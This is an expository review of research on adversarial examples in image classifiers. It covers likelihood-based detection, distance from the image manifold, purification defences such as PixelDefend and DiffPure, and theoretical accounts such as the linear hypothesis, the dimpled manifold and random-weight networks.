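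Only 175 of the 10,000 unaltered test images needed more than 4.5 bits per value to encode, compared with 9,874 of the copies with random noise added. An image at that threshold is about 10^1387 times less likely than an average test image. Yet the noise lowered the ResNet's accuracy only from 92.0 to 87.3 per cent.

Most of the drop in likelihood comes from the randomness of the noise, which adds a whole number from −8 to 8 to each value, with all 17 equally likely. Except where values are cut off at black or white, no model can encode this noise in fewer than log₂ 17 = 4.09 bits per value on average. Even a perfect model of the noisy images would therefore assign them a much lower likelihood than ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The low likelihood mainly reflects how grainy the images are, which has little to do with whether the classifier will get them wrong.

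Song and colleagues replied that networks tolerate random noise because of how they are built, and that nothing in the data guarantees this tolerance. To show this, they described a second classifier that copies the ResNet on images below 4.5 bits per value and guesses at random on the rest. On an ordinary test with unaltered images, it would be 90.6 per cent accurate and hardly distinguishable from the original, but on noisy images it would be 11.0 per cent accurate.

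The argument is sound, but it also shows the limits of the hypothesis. Both classifiers fit the same training data, and the noisy images are equally improbable for both, yet one labels 87 per cent of them correctly and the other 11 per cent. Low density therefore makes errors possible, but something else determines whether a classifier makes them.

### Foreign images with high likelihood

Density models can also err in the other direction, by assigning higher likelihoods to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind they were trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports this for PixelCNNs and two other kinds of density model, which were trained on photographs of everyday objects and tested on photographs of house numbers. It reports the same result for other pairs of datasets, including models trained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10. *On the Out-of-distribution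 Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) confirms the house-number result for a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10, the combination that Song and colleagues used. House numbers, which Song and colleagues themselves used as an example of foreign input, could therefore pass a test that flags only low likelihoods.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) traces the problem to image complexity. The models gave simpler images higher likelihoods, largely regardless of what the images showed. Once the researchers corrected for complexity, the same models became useful for detecting images from outside the training distribution.

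Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) explained this in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* by distinguishing density from mass. Most draws from a high-dimensional distribution land in its "typical set", which needn't include the points of highest density. The clean photograph in the earlier Gaussian example was such a point. The researchers therefore tested whether an image's likelihood was typical rather than high, and this caught several of the foreign datasets that had gone undetected.

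These failures don't overturn the results for adversarial examples, because an image with an unusually low likelihood does differ from the training images in some way, usually in its fine texture. But an image with a normal or high likelihood may still come from outside their distribution. Song and colleagues also found that their PixelCNN easily detected changes that lowered the likelihood but not changes that raised it. A smooth perturbation that adds little grain could well escape such a test.

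### Distance from the image manifold

A second way to check whether an image has left the distribution is to measure its distance from the image manifold. Nobody knows exactly where that manifold lies for real photographs, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew. It contains 28 × 28 pixel images of the letters A to J in 1000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For a given letter and font, the six numbers that describe these transformations determine the whole image.

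Stutz and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on these pictures, with a large perturbation budget of 0.3 of the brightness range. For each adversarial example, they searched for the nearest picture that the generator could have produced with the same letter and font. The search almost always returned the original test picture, and the distance to it was essentially the full length of the perturbation. So the attack had moved the picture away from the manifold at nearly a right angle. They got the same result from a cruder test on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each picture with a flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbours.

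They concluded that adversarial examples have zero probability, whereas Song and colleagues had claimed only that the probability is low. This is true for FONTS because the generator never changes certain background pixels, so it cannot produce a picture in which they have changed. But like other claims about the support, this one would fail if the pictures contained even slight Gaussian noise.

The right angle also can't show that attacks favour off-manifold directions, because random noise would have left the manifold at nearly the same angle. In a space of 784 dimensions, a random perturbation has on average only 6/784 of its squared length along a six-dimensional surface, so its component perpendicular to the surface has about 99.6 per cent of its full length. For the 50-dimensional surfaces in the EMNIST test, the figure is about 97 per cent.

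Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed an explanation of why decision boundaries run close to natural images. They also asked how much more an attacker must change an image to fool a classifier if the image has to stay on the manifold. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and then reconstructs it. Slightly changing one number at a time gives k directions in pixel space, and together these directions span a flat approximation to the manifold near that image.

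They then ran three versions of PGD under the L2 norm. The first was unconstrained, the second projected each step onto the approximate manifold, and the third removed the part of each step that lay along the manifold. The table gives the average distances as percentages of what the unconstrained attack needed. For comparison, it also gives the distance that Fawzi and colleagues' result predicts for an attack confined to a random k-dimensional subspace, which is √(n/k) times the minimum.

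| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per image (n) | 784 | 3072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the approximate manifold (k) | 16 | 128 | 3584 |
| Distance needed on the manifold | 364% | 623% | 570% |
| Predicted for a random subspace of the same size | 700% | 490% | 648% |
| Distance needed off the manifold | 103% | 101% | 102% |

An attacker who must stay on the approximate manifold has to move an image roughly four to six times as far as an unrestricted attacker, while one who must avoid the manifold needs almost no extra distance. Ordinary attacks will therefore nearly always leave it. The prediction for random subspaces suggests that off-manifold directions allow shorter attacks mainly because there are so many of them. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the manifold directions are about as hard to exploit as a random set of the same number of directions, and on MNIST they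 are considerably easier.

Shamir and colleagues also split the unconstrained perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. The on-manifold part produced 8, 4 and 2 per cent of the change in the classifier's scores on the three datasets, where the approximate manifolds contain 2, 4 and 2 per cent of the dimensions. Only the 8 per cent figure, for MNIST, differs much from what chance would give, and on that dataset the classifier was more sensitive along the manifold than off it.

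The two kinds of perturbation looked different, however. On MNIST, the on-manifold attack moved an 8 towards a 2 by opening its loops. On CIFAR-10, it turned the grass under an aeroplane blue, which seems to move the image towards the ship class. The off-manifold perturbations looked like faint noise around the object. On ImageNet, neither kind was visible, because an L2 change of less than 1 has little effect when spread over so many pixels.

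The ImageNet evidence has other limits. The autoencoder covered only two of the 1000 classes, goldfish and white sharks, and Shamir and colleagues evaluated its reconstructions on 100 test images. The reconstructions were on average 38.8 away from the original photographs, while the unconstrained attack needed a perturbation of only about 0.15. By this measure, unmodified photographs are about 260 times further from the approximate manifold than adversarial examples are from their originals. On CIFAR-10, where the autoencoder also covered two classes, the ratio was about 26. The attacks used only the local slope of the surface, so their directions could still be compared, but the approximation is far too coarse to establish whether a particular image is on the manifold.

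These experiments also don't measure how many dimensions the manifold has. Shamir and colleagues chose 16, 128 and 3584 when they designed the autoencoders, and they warn that these may be too high. If the manifold of ImageNet photographs had only 50 dimensions, moving within a random subspace of that size would require about 55 times the minimum distance, compared with 6.5 times for 3584 dimensions. The dimension of FONTS is known because its makers also chose it.

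### Moving images back

If improbability causes the error, making an adversarial image probable again should restore the right label. Song and colleagues tried this approach, which researchers call purification, in a defence named PixelDefend. It replaces each value in the image, in order, with the most probable value under the PixelCNN that lies within 16 steps of the input value. The classifier then labels the result.

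The strongest attack tested, with a budget of 8 steps, reduced the ResNet's accuracy to 0 per cent. PixelDefend raised it to 46 per cent, and combining PixelDefend with training on one-step adversarial examples raised it to 70 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by a few points.

This may not support a causal claim, because an adversarial perturbation is a precisely aimed pattern, and overwriting it may restore the label regardless of how probable the resulting image is. Song and colleagues also compare PixelDefend with a much simpler defence, which reduces the number of colours and smooths the picture without a model of probability. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, both defences kept accuracy at 78 per cent. Against the basic iterative method at 8 steps, the simpler defence's accuracy was 0 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for PixelDefend. The PixelCNN evidently contributed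 to the recovery, but part of the recovery didn't depend on it.

A more serious problem is that these attacks targeted the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the purification step can look for an image that will fool the classifier after purification. Song and colleagues tried this and concluded that such images were hard to find, but their failed search is weak evidence because their gradients vanished in the very deep combined network. Purifiers and detectors of this kind generally did badly once attackers took them into account. Song and colleagues report that others had bypassed several earlier detectors, and by 2018 Stutz and colleagues regarded adversarial training as the only defence shown to work well.

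Newer purifiers, of which DiffPure is the best known, use diffusion models, image generators trained to remove Gaussian noise. The purifier adds enough noise to the input to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to denoise the image. *ADBM* (2024) argues that earlier tests of DiffPure were too weak, because attackers hadn't followed the gradient through the whole process or averaged over enough random runs. Under its stronger attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 45.8 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent accuracy on clean images. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also reviews evidence that researchers had overestimated the benefits of diffusion models.

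In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the usual explanation for the remaining robustness, which was that added noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. They compared two purifiers on CIFAR-10. One used random numbers both to add noise and to remove it, and the other used them only to add it. When the attacker knew in advance only the random numbers used to add noise, the first purifier kept much of its robustness and the second lost nearly all of it. If the added noise had removed the perturbation's effect, both should have kept similar robustness. The first lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew both sets of numbers.

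Liu and colleagues concluded that the purifiers resist attack mainly because attackers can't predict their output, and that the purifiers' ability to remove adversarial perturbations can be weak. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) supports this with maps of how purifiers respond to small changes in the input. Purification seldom restored the response to the clean image, and more often smoothed or redirected the perturbation. So a purifier that restores the correct label hasn't necessarily returned the image to the natural distribution.

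Reported accuracy is much higher for the latest purifiers. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) changes the image step by step, using a diffusion model at several noise levels at once. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, is 88.6 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for DiffPure and 66.0 per cent for the best adversarially trained network in the paper's comparison. But a model of clean images was apparently not enough to maintain this accuracy under a stricter attack that followed the full purification process. A version that relied only on such a model dropped to 71.1 per cent, while one that also included a model of adversarial perturbations kept 87.5 per cent.

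Wesego and Rooshenas also tested DiffBreak, an attack that uses smooth, large-scale changes and a measure of visual similarity instead of a pixel budget. It reduced the accuracy of standard diffusion purifiers to 0 per cent, while the version of TARO with a perturbation model kept 90.1 per cent. They were testing their own defence, on 64 images for DiffBreak and 128 for the stricter attack, and they warn that poorly designed attacks can greatly inflate results for such defences. The failure of the standard purifiers is therefore firmer evidence than TARO's high score. That failure also fits the weakness of likelihood models, since smooth perturbations stay closer to the statistics of natural images and are harder for a denoiser to detect.

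Detection has made more progress by testing batches of images instead of single ones. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. It takes the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer, and measures how widely they vary across the batch and how much they change when random noise is added to each image. A permutation test, which reshuffles the two sets many times, controls the rate of false alarms. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, ten images were enough to detect an attack almost every time, and the method also remained effective against an attack designed to evade it.

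So adversarial images differ measurably from clean ones as a group, even at small perturbation budgets. But the test uses the features of the classifier under attack, so it may be detecting the disturbance that the attack causes inside that classifier rather than anything unnatural about the image itself. Zhou and colleagues also point out that harmless changes in the incoming images can produce a positive result, so the test can show that a batch is different but not that anyone has attacked it.

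### Errors inside the distribution

Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples on the manifold. They changed the numbers from which a generator produces a picture, rather than the pixels, to find a picture that the classifier got wrong. On FONTS they used the true generator, so the results were slightly different shifts, rotations and other transformations of the same letter. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, they trained a separate generator for each class to keep the true label from changing. The attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8, for instance, or the collar of a pullover.

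These examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones, but they existed on every dataset. Stutz and colleagues call them generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on new images from the same distribution. Their evidence comes from classifiers trained on 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, except against adversarially trained networks. The link between test error and on-manifold attack success was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were less faithful.

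This is better evidence than any measurement of angles that on-manifold and off-manifold errors really differ. Training on more data from the natural distribution corrects errors on the manifold, where those data lie, but does little about errors off the manifold, where there are no data however large the training set.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, went further and reported that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. One of their attacks also changes the numbers fed into a generator. The table shows the accuracy that remains under this attack and under ordinary PGD, for networks with standard training and networks trained on one of the two kinds of adversarial example.

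| Dataset and training | Ordinary PGD | Attack through a generator |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, trained on PGD examples | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| MNIST, trained on generator examples | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on PGD examples | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on generator examples | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.0% | 0.3% |
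| ImageNet, trained on PGD examples | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet, trained on generator examples | 0.0% | 27.5% |

For networks with standard training, the generator attack did better only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. It did much better against networks trained to resist PGD. The two columns also aren't directly comparable, because the generator attack has no limit on how much it can change the pixels and may succeed simply because it makes bigger changes.

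Xiao and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on CIFAR-10, with both attacks under an L2 limit. They found the 500 directions in which the images of a class vary most and the 500 in which they vary least. An attack confined to the first set reduced a standard network's accuracy to 12 per cent, and one confined to the second set reduced it to 22 per cent. For perturbations of equal size, the network was therefore more vulnerable along the directions in which natural images vary most. This agrees better with Shamir and colleagues' MNIST result than with their CIFAR-10 result. But a flat space of 500 dimensions only roughly approximates a curved manifold, and it contains many images that would not occur as photographs.

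The clearest case of errors inside the distribution comes from computer graphics. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered about half a million pictures of three-dimensional objects of the kind an object-recognition dataset might contain, each against a plain background. They drew the camera and lighting settings from ranges fixed in advance, so they knew exactly which pictures could occur. Ten numbers describe the camera and eleven describe each of the one to four lights, so between 21 and 54 numbers determine the whole picture for a given object.

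CMA-Search starts from a correctly classified picture and tries small changes to the camera or lighting settings, staying within the allowed ranges. It keeps the more promising changes and varies them again, without using gradients. For a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, changing the camera position produced a misclassified picture in 71 per cent of cases, with an average change of 1.83 per cent of the range. Changing the lighting did so in 42 per cent of cases, with an average change of 6.5 per cent. For three transformer networks, camera changes produced misclassified pictures in about 85 per cent of cases.

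These pictures come from the training distribution by construction, so a small change can cause an error without taking a picture out of the distribution. But the networks weren't very accurate. The ResNet labelled only 75 per cent of new pictures correctly, even of objects it had seen in training, so it isn't surprising that most of the correctly labelled ones have a mislabelled one nearby. A small camera movement can also shift every edge in the picture, so the change in pixel values may be much larger than an ordinary attack allows. Madan and colleagues extended the search to ImageNet by using another network to generate new views of photographs. They found errors by a ResNet and by CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, but they describe the views as only approximately in-distribution.

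### Why ordinary attacks miss these errors

Ordinary attacks leave the manifold even though errors also exist on it. PGD searches for any error within a small limit on pixel changes, and only a few per cent of the available directions lie along the manifold. An attack that follows the gradient therefore moves mostly off the manifold, and usually crosses the decision boundary long before it could reach an on-manifold error. In Shamir and colleagues' experiments, on-manifold errors were about four to six times as far from the original image as the errors that ordinary attacks found.

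Xiao and colleagues analysed this for an artificial problem in which each class is a Gaussian. In a direction where the class has variance λ, a step of length δ from its centre raises the loss by δ²/(2λ), so a step of fixed length raises the loss most where the data vary least. If the data lie exactly on a flat surface, λ is zero in every direction perpendicular to it, and the loss in those directions has no upper limit. An attacker who maximises the loss will therefore choose them, even though steps along the surface also raise it. However, this result partly follows from the choice of loss, which measures how improbable a point is. Leaving the distribution raises that loss whether or not the label changes.

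The training results in the table above don't depend on this assumption. On CIFAR-10, training on PGD examples raised accuracy from 5.4 to 50.2 per cent under PGD, but only from 3.4 to 8.5 per cent under the generator attack. Training on generator examples made the network more robust to the generator attack and slightly less robust to PGD. So the two attacks exploit largely separate weaknesses, and a network can have both. On MNIST, a network that Xiao and colleagues trained on both kinds of example kept about 96 per cent accuracy against either attack.

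An error inside the distribution can still be extremely rare. Madan and colleagues showed this with a simpler problem, classifying points drawn uniformly from two separate cubes. Their networks were more than 99 per cent accurate on new points, yet CMA-Search found an error within the same cube from almost every starting point, unless the training set was very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the amount of data needed for robustness almost a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million training points weren't enough. The probability density was the same at the misclassified points as at the correctly classified points around them, but the misclassified points filled so little of the cube that random test points seldom landed on them.

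## Why does a small step off the distribution change the answer?

Standard training lowers the average loss over the natural distribution, so a classifier's answers where that distribution has almost no mass have almost no effect on training. An ordinary test averages over the same distribution, so Song and colleagues' hypothetical classifier does well on it despite guessing at random on noisy images. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2014 that anyone who wants a model to resist perturbations must build that into the training procedure, because standard training doesn't require it.

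Training doesn't constrain a classifier's answers off the distribution. This explains how errors there survive training, but not why they lie so close to photographs. A classifier could meet the training objective equally well by giving the right answer for every image within a wide margin of a photograph and making all its mistakes on images of pure static. Something else must bring the decision boundary close to photographs, and only in some directions, since classifiers mostly tolerate random noise.

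A short formula makes the puzzle more precise. Let s(x) be the score of the right class minus the score of a rival class, so the boundary between them is where s(x) = 0. If s is close to a straight-line function near the image, the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has an L2 length of about

s(x) / ‖∇s(x)‖,

where ∇s(x) is the gradient of s with respect to the pixel values. Standard training pushes s(x) up on the training images. It restrains the gradient mainly along directions in which those images differ from one another, because a steep slope there could carry a neighbouring image across the boundary. In the remaining directions a large gradient costs nothing. Most of the explanations below are accounts of why the gradient actually becomes large there.

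### The linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues start with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x. To raise it, the fast gradient sign method adds the perturbation η = ε · sign(w), which changes the score by

w·η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. The budget ε doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so if m stays the same, the attacker's effect grows in proportion to n. With ε = 4/255 and ImageNet's 150,528 values, the change in score is about 2360m. This is as large as the effect of switching 2360 average pixel values from black to white, though no single value has moved by more than four steps.

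Deep networks are nonlinear overall, but people build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The most common is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks inherit the weakness of linear models. Their one-step attack demonstrated this weakness in a linear MNIST classifier, and its success on deep networks supports their argument.

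Tanay and Griffin reply that the score w·x grows too. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image gets larger, both w·x and w·η grow in proportion to n, and their ratio doesn't change. They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, with a little random noise added at both sizes. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each set, a classifier that places a flat boundary with as wide a gap as possible on either side. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. Making them misclassify 99 per cent of the test digits took a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Both lengths amount to a typical change of 0.16 per pixel, so the attack was just as visible in the larger images, even though they had more than fifty times as many dimensions.

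The reply holds for enlarged digits but not for every linear classifier. Interpolation stretches the image and the learned weights together, so the products wᵢxᵢ keep adding up as they did. If the weights were unrelated to the image, the products would have random signs and mostly cancel. The score would then grow only like √n while the attacker's effect still grew like n, so high dimension would make the classifier fragile. The linear account therefore needs an extra premise about how the weights relate to the images, which Goodfellow and colleagues didn't supply.

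Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5000 images of each class gave no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person would then also be unsure of the class. Linearity in high dimensions is therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples. The MNIST attacks on linear models also look different from attacks on deep networks. The MNIST perturbations are plainly visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas the ImageNet perturbations for deep networks are faint and look like noise.

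### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that adversarial examples arise when the boundary is tilted. The simplest linear classifier places the boundary halfway between the average images of the two classes, at a right angle to the line that joins them. To cross it, an attacker must make the image look substantially more like the other class. But if ordinary images hardly vary in some direction z, the boundary can tilt so that the score depends more and more on movement along z, while the labels of those images hardly change. An attacker can then cross the boundary by moving an image along z, without making it look much more like the other class.

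If the data don't vary along z, tilting the boundary by θ degrees changes no labels and multiplies every image's distance to the boundary by cos θ. At 89.9 degrees, the boundary is about 570 times closer than with no tilt. The result is similar if the data vary slightly along z. Tanay and Griffin calculate that if the variance along z is a millionth of the variance in the other relevant direction, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2 per cent of labels. By the same cosine rule, that increase brings the boundary roughly six times closer to typical images.

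This shows that a classifier can be accurate and fragile at once. They attribute the tilt of the boundary during training to overfitting. They trained SVMs on the 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages a classifier from fitting individual training images too closely. With the strongest penalty, the weights pointed within about 4 degrees of the line between the two averages. With weak penalties, the angle rose to about 83 degrees, the training error approached zero and the test error went up. The weights then depended mostly on low-variance directions, and the perturbations looked like faint noise, as they do for deep networks.

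Tanay and Griffin only hypothesise that something similar happens in deep networks, and the evidence since then is mostly unfavourable. More training data should reduce overfitting, yet Stutz and colleagues found that it barely changed the success of ordinary attacks on networks with standard training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that dropout and model averaging, two common remedies for overfitting, didn't make networks much more robust. Regularisation isn't dependable even for linear models. After Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits so that every direction had equal variance, the best-performing penalty gave a test error of only 1.5 per cent, but a perturbation of length about 10^-18 was enough to change a label.

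However, any process that leaves a large weight on a direction in which photographs hardly vary would tilt the boundary, even without overfitting.

### The dimpled manifold

Shamir and colleagues suggest such a process, which they illustrate with a flat sheet of data at half height in a three-dimensional box. Clusters of red and blue points alternate on the sheet like the squares of a chessboard. In their simulation, the trained network's boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls one might expect between the colours. Moving a red point down by a tiny amount therefore makes the network classify it as blue.

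They divide training into two phases. In the *clinging phase*, the boundary moves close to the data. Where it starts well above the sheet, it is on the right side of the blue points and the wrong side of the red ones, so training pushes it down at the red points and doesn't move it at the blue ones. Where it starts below the sheet, training pushes it up. In the slower *dimpling phase*, training bends the boundary slightly around each cluster. A steep gradient at right angles to the sheet makes this easier, because a shallow dimple then gives each point a confident label. By the formula above, the steep gradient also puts an adversarial example close to every point.

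In this model, the perturbations are small because the dimples are shallow, and they look like noise because they point away from the sheet rather than towards the other class. The model also fits the measurements in the last section, where attackers had to go four to six times as far if they stayed on the approximate manifold. Adversarial training would make the dimples deeper, which is harder to learn and may reduce accuracy on clean images.

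There is little direct evidence of two phases for real images. Shamir and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured the average distance from test images to the boundary during training. The distance fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training set) and then fluctuated without falling further. This is the predicted pattern, but they acknowledge that the distance was already small before training began. In thousands of dimensions, even a random boundary tends to pass close to any given image, so clinging can't be the main reason the boundary is near. They also don't explain why adversarial examples transfer between different networks.

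Later measurements give the model mixed support. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label of each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then the shortest at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and it also stayed small for most mixtures of these directions. For a network with standard training, perturbations became noticeable only beyond about the fiftieth direction. These results fit a boundary that lies close to the data across many directions, but not a purely linear classifier. With ten classes, a linear classifier has only nine independent differences between scores, so an exact search would find no further directions after nine.

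But Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter near test images, whereas Shamir and colleagues expected sharper turns around the deeper dimples. Both could be right if the deep dimples have flat bottoms and the sharp turns lie elsewhere, but nobody has shown this.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) make the main published objection to the dimpled manifold model in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They argue that leaving the manifold can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial examples also exist on it. This limits the model's scope but doesn't refute it, because the model tries to explain why the nearest errors are off the manifold. Errors on the manifold can have a separate cause, such as too little training data.

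### Random weights

A tiny change to the input can flip even an untrained network's answer. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri studied networks with independent Gaussian weights and a single output, whose sign is the answer. They proved that for any fixed nonzero input, a tiny step along the gradient almost certainly flips the sign, provided the network has a fixed number of layers and each layer is wide enough.

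Bartlett and colleagues' proof builds on the case that Tanay and Griffin's reply does not cover. If w points in a random direction, the products wᵢxᵢ mostly cancel, and the distance from x to the boundary, |w·x| / ‖w‖, is typically about ‖x‖/√n. For an ImageNet-sized image, that is 1/388 of ‖x‖. The proof shows that a random ReLU network behaves like a random linear function near x, because its gradient hardly changes over a region larger than the step needed to reach the boundary. The constants in the proof get worse as layers are added. If depth grows as a power of the input dimension, the output becomes practically constant and the adversarial examples disappear.

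These networks are untrained, so their sensitivity can't come from patterns in data. They also have no correct answers, so a changed output isn't an error, and training might remove the sensitivity. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay linear enough for the result to apply to them.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show how part of the initial randomness can survive training. Their network has d inputs and m neurons:

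N(x) = u₁ · max(w₁·x, 0) + … + uₘ · max(wₘ·x, 0).

Training adjusts the vectors wᵢ and leaves the numbers uᵢ fixed. All the data lie in a flat subspace P, and ℓ of the d dimensions are at right angles to it. When the network trains on an image x, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a multiple of x, so every update lies within P. The part of wᵢ at right angles to P keeps its random initial value, however long training lasts. This part has no effect on the data, because its dot product with any image in P is zero, but it affects the output once an attacker moves an image out of P.

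With the usual initial weights, and with k of the m neurons active at an image, the gradient at right angles to P almost certainly has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md).

If half the neurons are active and nearly all dimensions lie outside P, this is about 0.5, however large d is. Melamed and colleagues argue that the network's output on the least confident training images grows no faster than a power of log d, because the loss there becomes too small to drive further learning. The length of a typical image grows like √d, so in high dimensions a step that is tiny compared with the image's length should be enough to reach the boundary.

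A large gradient at a single point doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, so they also proved that one exists. Moving forwards or backwards along a single direction can flip the answer for any image in P. The proof requires far more dimensions outside P than neurons, so even for images of ImageNet's size it would cover networks of only about 200 neurons. They regard this as a limitation of the proof technique rather than of the effect.

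If leftover weights cause the fragility, shrinking them should make a network harder to fool, even with the same data and labels. Melamed and colleagues tested this by training three-layer networks on artificial data from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions, and on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. They divided the first layer's initial weights by larger and larger factors and measured how far PGD had to move an input to change the network's answer. The distance increased for unrestricted attacks and for attacks outside the data's subspace, but hardly at all for attacks within it. L2 regularisation, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, also moved the decision boundary farther from the data in small demonstrations.

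In this setting, the error occurs because the input is improbable. The network gives arbitrary answers off the subspace because no training image constrained the weights that matter there. No pattern in the data predicts the label along directions off the subspace, so the attack doesn't exploit a shortcut in the stronger sense of a learned predictive cue.

Real photographs don't meet the proof's conditions exactly. Melamed and colleagues calculate that 216 of CIFAR-10's 3072 dimensions hold 95 per cent of the variance, so the rest still hold 5 per cent. Training therefore changes the weights in those directions, though perhaps slowly. The manifold of photographs is also presumably curved, a case the researchers list as an open problem. The result proves that adversarial examples can arise without a predictive pattern, but it doesn't establish what share of those on ImageNet do.

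### How much of image space does each class fill?

Salvatore and colleagues study all the images that a network assigns to a class with probability above 0.9, rather than the boundary near one photograph. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold. They hypothesize that it extends in so many directions that it comes close to every possible image, whereas photographs of the class vary in only a few. If so, an attacker can move any image into the class with a small change.

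To sample the set for "cat", they start with an image of uniform random noise. They repeatedly change it to raise the network's probability for "cat", clip the values to the allowed range, and stop when the probability passes 0.9. For a standard network the result still looks like noise. They collect up to a million such images and compute the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the directions in which the images vary most, second most, and so on. Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio,

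(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²).

It equals 1 if all the variation is along one line, and n if the variation is equal in every direction.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8 per cent accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3060 out of a possible 3072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second method, which compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave about 20 for the photographs and at least 500 for the network's images. On ImageNet, where the threshold was 0.8, a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. The figures for CLIP were similar, and just as high when the researchers replaced a description such as "a photo of a bedroom" with a string of random letters.

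Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. More robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. They also required the search to move the starting noise further to reach an image they classified with high confidence. In the most robust networks, a few classes had especially low ratios, between 80 and 140, and the search produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer for these classes. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

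Starting from random noise affects the estimate, and for standard networks the noise may account for nearly all of the estimate. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its true participation ratio is n. A finite sample of N images gives slightly less, about n / (1 + n/N). The last column of the table gives this value for a million images of unmodified noise.

| Network | Values per image | Photographs of a class | Images sampled from the network | A million images of pure noise |
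|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 3072 | about 10 | about 3060 | 3063 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 3072 | about 10 | about 250 | 3063 |
| ImageNet, standard | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | about 130,800 |

For the standard networks, the sampled images vary almost exactly as the starting noise does, as one would expect if the search hardly moved them. Salvatore and colleagues did find that the distance moved falls towards zero for networks with the highest ratios. The figure of 3060 is therefore mainly a property of the noise. The experiment does show that an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat lies close to almost any image of static. The figure of 250 can't be an effect of the starting noise alone, since every network started from the same kind of noise.

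In the strict mathematical sense, the set has all 3072 dimensions whether or not the network is robust, because the network's scores change continuously. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the sampled images spread over those dimensions.

An earlier experiment without noise images also indicates that the regions a network confidently assigns to a class are large. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched for confident images of a target class, starting from a CIFAR-10 training image of another class and changing it only within a randomly chosen flat subspace. They increased the subspace's dimension until the search usually succeeded. Fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, which by their definition gives each class an effective dimension of over 3000. Starting from other kinds of image made no difference.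 But the search could travel any distance, so the result doesn't show that these regions come within an invisible step of a photograph.

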